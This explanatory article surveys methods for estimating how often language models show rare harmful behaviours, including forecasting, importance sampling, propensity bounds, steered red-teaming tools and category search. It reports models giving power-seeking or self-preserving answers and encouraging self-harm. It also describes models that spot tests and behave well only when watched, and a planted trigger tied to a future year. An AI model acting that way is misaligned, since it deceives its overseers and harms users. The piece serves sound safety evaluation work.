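Erik Jones, who led the 2023 work on ARCA, later took a different approach to rare behaviours. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sample of requests and uses each one's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the target behaviour. This distinguishes a request with a probability of 1% from one with zero, which a single harmless reply can't do. If the target is a fixed text, one run of the model gives the probability exactly.

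They then ask how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. They assume that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. Equivalently, the score −log(−log Q(n)) rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to larger n.

Suppose the top request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the top request in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −4 to −3, shrinking in size by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in requests, the top request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.6%, and the top request in 100,000 about 2%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests would have seen no probability above about 0.1%.

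Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n requests.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour, or 1 − (1 − e(x_1)) × … × (1 − e(x_n)).

The total risk can be high even when each request carries little risk. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the chosen output, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

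In the main tests, a Claude model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. Forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 requests, made from 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. These forecasts used only the top ten scores. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

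In a further experiment, a model wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers forecast the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions when given the worst of these prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

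These forecasts all assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests in use. Requests that a Claude model writes on instruction don't match the distribution for any real product. Jones and colleagues note that adversaries adapt to the model and that users find new applications for it. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would span six.

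Adding an optimised string to the sample wouldn't improve the forecast. The line describes the top of a random sample, and an input that a search chose for its high score would tilt the line. The forecast also wouldn't reveal a planted trigger. The model may respond to ordinary requests exactly as a clean model would, and their top ten scores then wouldn't reveal the one phrase that sets off the behaviour.

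### Giving rare inputs their true weight

Importance sampling offers a way to include inputs that a search has favoured. The auditor draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the behaviour common, then corrects for having done so:

rate = average over x drawn from q of [p_use(x)/q(x)] × e(x)

In the example of the insults, suppose q picks the garbled string half the time and a poem request the other half. The string gets a weight of 10^−45/0.5, or 2 × 10^−45, and the poem requests get a weight of 10^−4/0.5, or 2 × 10^−4. The average is then

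0.5 × 2 × 10^−45 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 2 × 10^−4 × 0.001 ≈ 10^−7

which is the rate calculated earlier. The string does no harm to the estimate even though it makes up half of the sample.

The correction requires both p_use(x) and q(x) for every input drawn. A trained investigator could serve as q, because anyone with access to it can compute the probability of each input it proposes. GCG returns a string without a probability. The distribution q must also cover every input that matters. If q never produces a poem request, the estimate will be almost zero, and the auditor won't be able to detect the error from the sample.

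*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a test of this idea by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The task was to estimate how often a small model would produce a chosen token under greedy decoding when its input came from a known distribution, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters. The tokens in each input were independent, so the researchers could compute an input's probability exactly and avoid the problem of not knowing p_use.

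ARC built q in two ways. One method keeps the tokens independent but makes each more probable if, on average, its gradient suggests that it raises the target's logit. The other samples whole inputs in proportion to

p(x) × exp(target logit/T)

where p(x) is the known input distribution and T is a temperature. It uses Metropolis–Hastings, with proposed swaps guided by gradients in the manner of GCG. This makes GCG's machinery part of a method for estimating a rate, because the correction by p(x)/q(x) follows the search.

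The targets had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. That many plain samples would include a one-in-a-million target only about 6% of the time. Both kinds of importance sampling gave better estimates than the other methods. The version that samples tokens independently did better on smaller models, and the Metropolis–Hastings version did better on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

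ARC also tried to estimate the probability without finding any input that produces the token, an approach it calls activation extrapolation. The best version splits the hidden state from which the model computes its logits into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines the first part of every sample with the second part of every other sample. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one input out of 10,000. Among 65,000 samples, probably none would have two unusual parts. But about seven would have an unusual first part and about seven an unusual second part, so over 40 of the roughly four billion combinations would have both. The estimate is about one in 100 million, which is correct if the parts are independent.

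This method did worse than importance sampling in the tests, but there are cases where no search can work. ARC's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of how often that hash will appear. In such a case, a failed search would not be evidence that the model is safe.

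The experiments used models with one to four layers, single-token outputs and inputs that don't resemble real requests. ARC acknowledges that the behaviours people worry about involve long replies or actions in the world. It still pursues methods based on model internals because some failures may never appear in a sample. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC now hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the algorithm a model has learned and a description of the inputs it will receive.

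### A lower bound on one input's risk

The same idea can apply to replies. For a single input x, e(x) may be far too small to measure by sampling, and an investigator in training would then have no successes to learn from. Transluce's propensity bound, or PRBO, is computed by sampling replies from a second model that shows the behaviour more readily, then adjusting for how unlikely the audited model is to write them.

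Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the quantity that the method averages. If S(x, y) scores how strongly the reply y shows the behaviour and λ is a weight, the bound is

log average over y from p_m of exp(λS(x, y)) ≥ average over y from q of [λS(x, y) + log p_m(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

where q(y|x) is the probability that the second model writes y. The inequality follows from the fact that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The left side isn't a probability, because it counts strong cases more heavily than weak ones. But if the behaviour is either present or absent, and q writes only replies that show it, the score can drop out and the bound becomes

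log e(x) ≥ average over y from q of [log p_m(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

Suppose only two possible replies to x contain an insult, and the audited model writes them with probabilities 0.0009 and 0.0001, so the elicitation probability is 0.001. If q writes each half the time, the ratios p_m/q are 0.0018 and 0.0002. Importance sampling averages the ratios and gets 0.001. The propensity bound averages their logarithms, and the exponential of that average is 0.0006. The bound is exact only if q writes the two replies in the audited model's nine-to-one proportion.

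The bound is usually somewhat less accurate, but logarithms vary less than ratios, which can differ by many orders of magnitude between long replies. The bound also improves gradually as a prompt makes the behaviour more likely, even while every sampled reply is still harmless. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles Transluce, reports that investigators trained with the bound found ordinary-seeming prompts to which open models responded by encouraging self-harm.

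The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is evidence that the behaviour is possible after this input, but a low value may only mean that q produces the wrong replies. The estimate therefore can't be used to certify that a model is safe. It also covers only e(x), for inputs an investigator proposes, so the auditor still has to supply p_use(x).

### Following a less safe model back to the original

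Logit path extrapolation, another method from 2026, also uses a second model in which the behaviour is common. The test used the chat model Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the tendency to refuse removed. At every token, the method mixes the two models' logits, with a weight α on the original and 1 − α on the modified version. Once the mixture complied with a harmful request less than about 50% of the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. This makes it possible to measure the rate where it is high enough to see, then extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the rate for the original model.

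For example, suppose 100 replies at each of four settings include these numbers of bad ones:

| Weight on the original model | Bad replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1 |

A straight line through the logarithms gives an elicitation probability of about one in 3,300 for the original model. This estimate took only 400 replies, but a single reply can change it substantially. If the last row had contained two bad replies instead of one, the estimate would have been about one in 1,100.

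The developers tested whether the method could tell which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts, using only requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. It separated these from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies, and better than importance sampling did. This shows that the method can sort requests by risk. It is weaker evidence that the estimated probabilities are accurate, because the estimates could rank every request correctly and still all be wrong by the same factor.

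The straight line was observed in one pair of models, and it might not hold if the two versions misbehave in different ways. For example, if the modified model insults people with swear words and the original does so only through sarcasm, the mixture will show how quickly the swearing disappears, and the extrapolated rate will miss the sarcasm. As with the propensity bound, the result is an elicitation probability for a given request, not a rate in use.

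### Measuring behaviour in written scenarios

Many auditors have one model test another in conversation instead of searching for strings. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open tool, starts from a description of a behaviour. One model interprets the description, writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, and plays the user and any software tools. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

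Bloom writes every scenario to elicit the behaviour, so this rate doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in use. Gupta and colleagues say that there is no ground truth to compare the rate with. They instead gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways and checked whether Bloom could distinguish these models from unmodified ones. It could for nine of the ten behaviours, but not for self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed about as often.

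Elicitation rates also depend on which model runs the test. When different models played the user in the same scenarios, the gap between normal models and models with a hidden instruction to be increasingly peppy was about 6 points with Claude Opus 4.1 and only 1 point with GPT-5. The rates are still useful for comparing two models under the same conditions, and Gupta and colleagues advise reporting them with the full configuration.

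BLOOM-WILT, from August 2026, adds a search to this process. On the input side, the auditing model revises its opening message and strategy using the scores of earlier conversations. On the output side, the program steers the audited model's replies. At each token, it compares the model's normal probabilities with its probabilities when instructed to show the behaviour, and favours tokens that are plausible under both. It also excludes any token whose normal probability is too low.

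The developers compared several methods on 100 scenarios in which Qwen3.5-4B might encourage self-harm. The score is the judge's average rating as a percentage, so 50% doesn't mean that half of the conversations showed the behaviour:

| Method | Average behaviour score |
|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| Best of several conversations per scenario | 51.0% |
| Two token-level searches over the auditor's message | 31.7% and 33.5% |
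| Revised conversation strategy | 66.2% |
| Steered replies | 99.5% |
| Revised strategy and steered replies | 100% |

All the methods except the first used the same amount of computing. Searching over tokens was less effective than rerunning the conversation and keeping the worst result. These searches didn't use gradients, so the result is only weak evidence about GCG, but it suggests that rewriting a whole message is a better use of computing time than adding tokens to it. Across four small models and eight behaviours, the full method scored higher than Bloom's ordinary procedure in 30 of 32 comparisons.

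The 100% figure doesn't measure how often the model encourages self-harm. Suppose that at ten points in a reply, the harmful continuation has a 30% chance under the original model and a 90% chance under the steered version. That reply is then 3^10, or about 59,000, times as common in the sample as it would be without steering. Excluding improbable tokens doesn't prevent this, because each of those ten continuations still has a 30% chance under the original model. To estimate the rate, the auditor would have to weight each reply by p_m(y|x)/q(y|x), as in importance sampling, and average over all the sampled replies, including the harmless ones.

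Keeping the worst of several conversations also inflates the score, which is why it rose from 23.5% to 51.0% without any steering. These methods supply examples of failures. A developer can read a steered conversation to see how the failure unfolds, or use it to train a monitor, without knowing how often the failure occurs.

### Searching for kinds of request

The poem requests in the opening example mattered because there were many of them. Abstractive red-teaming, the category search by Rahn and colleagues, looks directly for such groups of requests and scores each group by the average violation over many requests in it.

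The search used two algorithms. The first trains the model that writes the categories, rewarding it for categories with high scores. The model that writes the individual requests isn't trained on this reward, so its requests stay varied and natural. The second algorithm keeps a pool of the worst requests found so far and uses a language model to identify what they have in common. It turns the answer into a new category, then tests requests from variations of that category and from random categories. The second algorithm usually improved faster, especially when the auditor could test only a few requests.

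Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against 12 principles, such as not being sexist and not encouraging illegal behaviour. When asked for funny names for university courses for women, one model began with sexist ones. Another was far more likely to write that AI would come to rule humanity when a question about the future of technology was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. Finding a single question that produced this answer would not have shown that the language, the topic and the format all contributed.

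A category also makes p_use measurable, because a classifier can count how many logged requests fit a description, whereas no log will contain a given optimised string. If 20 requests in a million fit and 5% of the replies to them break the principle, the category adds 10^−6 to the rate, or 1,000 cases per billion requests. This assumes that the generated requests resemble those real users write in that category. The 5% should also be measured on fresh requests, because a category that scored highest among hundreds probably did so partly by luck. The total over the categories found is only a minimum for the whole rate, since the search may have missed others.

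### Contrived scenarios and suspicious models

All of these estimates can be wrong if the test itself changes the model's behaviour. In the simplest case, the request asks for the behaviour being tested. Abstractive red-teaming accounts for this in its reward, and BLOOM-WILT's judge lowers its score when the auditor's messages directly instruct the model to misbehave. Some real users do ask for insults, but an auditor can count those cases separately, since insulting people on request is a different problem from insulting them unprompted.

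Scenarios can also put more pressure on a model than real work does. Scale AI's PropensityBench tests models under conditions such as shortages of computing resources, offers of more authority, threats of replacement and reduced oversight. Varying one condition at a time can show what affects a behaviour, but to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use, we also need to know how often each condition arises. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of tasks that involve a threat of replacement and in 0.1% of other tasks. If one task in 10,000 involves such a threat, the model breaks the rule in about 0.102% of all tasks, and only about a fiftieth of those violations occur under threat.

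A capable model may also recognise a contrived scenario as a test and adjust its replies, as BLOOM-WILT's developers warn. ARC describes the extreme case of a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training.

Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves even if it recognises only some of them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes a situation is real. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate will be close to ten times that. Tests can also overstate the rate if the model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and does things it would not do to a real person.

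BLOOM-WILT's developers suggest building scenarios from real users' messages and extending the conversations to ten or more turns. ARC proposes defining a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use, then estimating how often the model would behave catastrophically on inputs drawn from it. This estimate could show that the model would misbehave on some inputs, but it wouldn't measure how often the model would do so in use, because the distribution wouldn't match real traffic.
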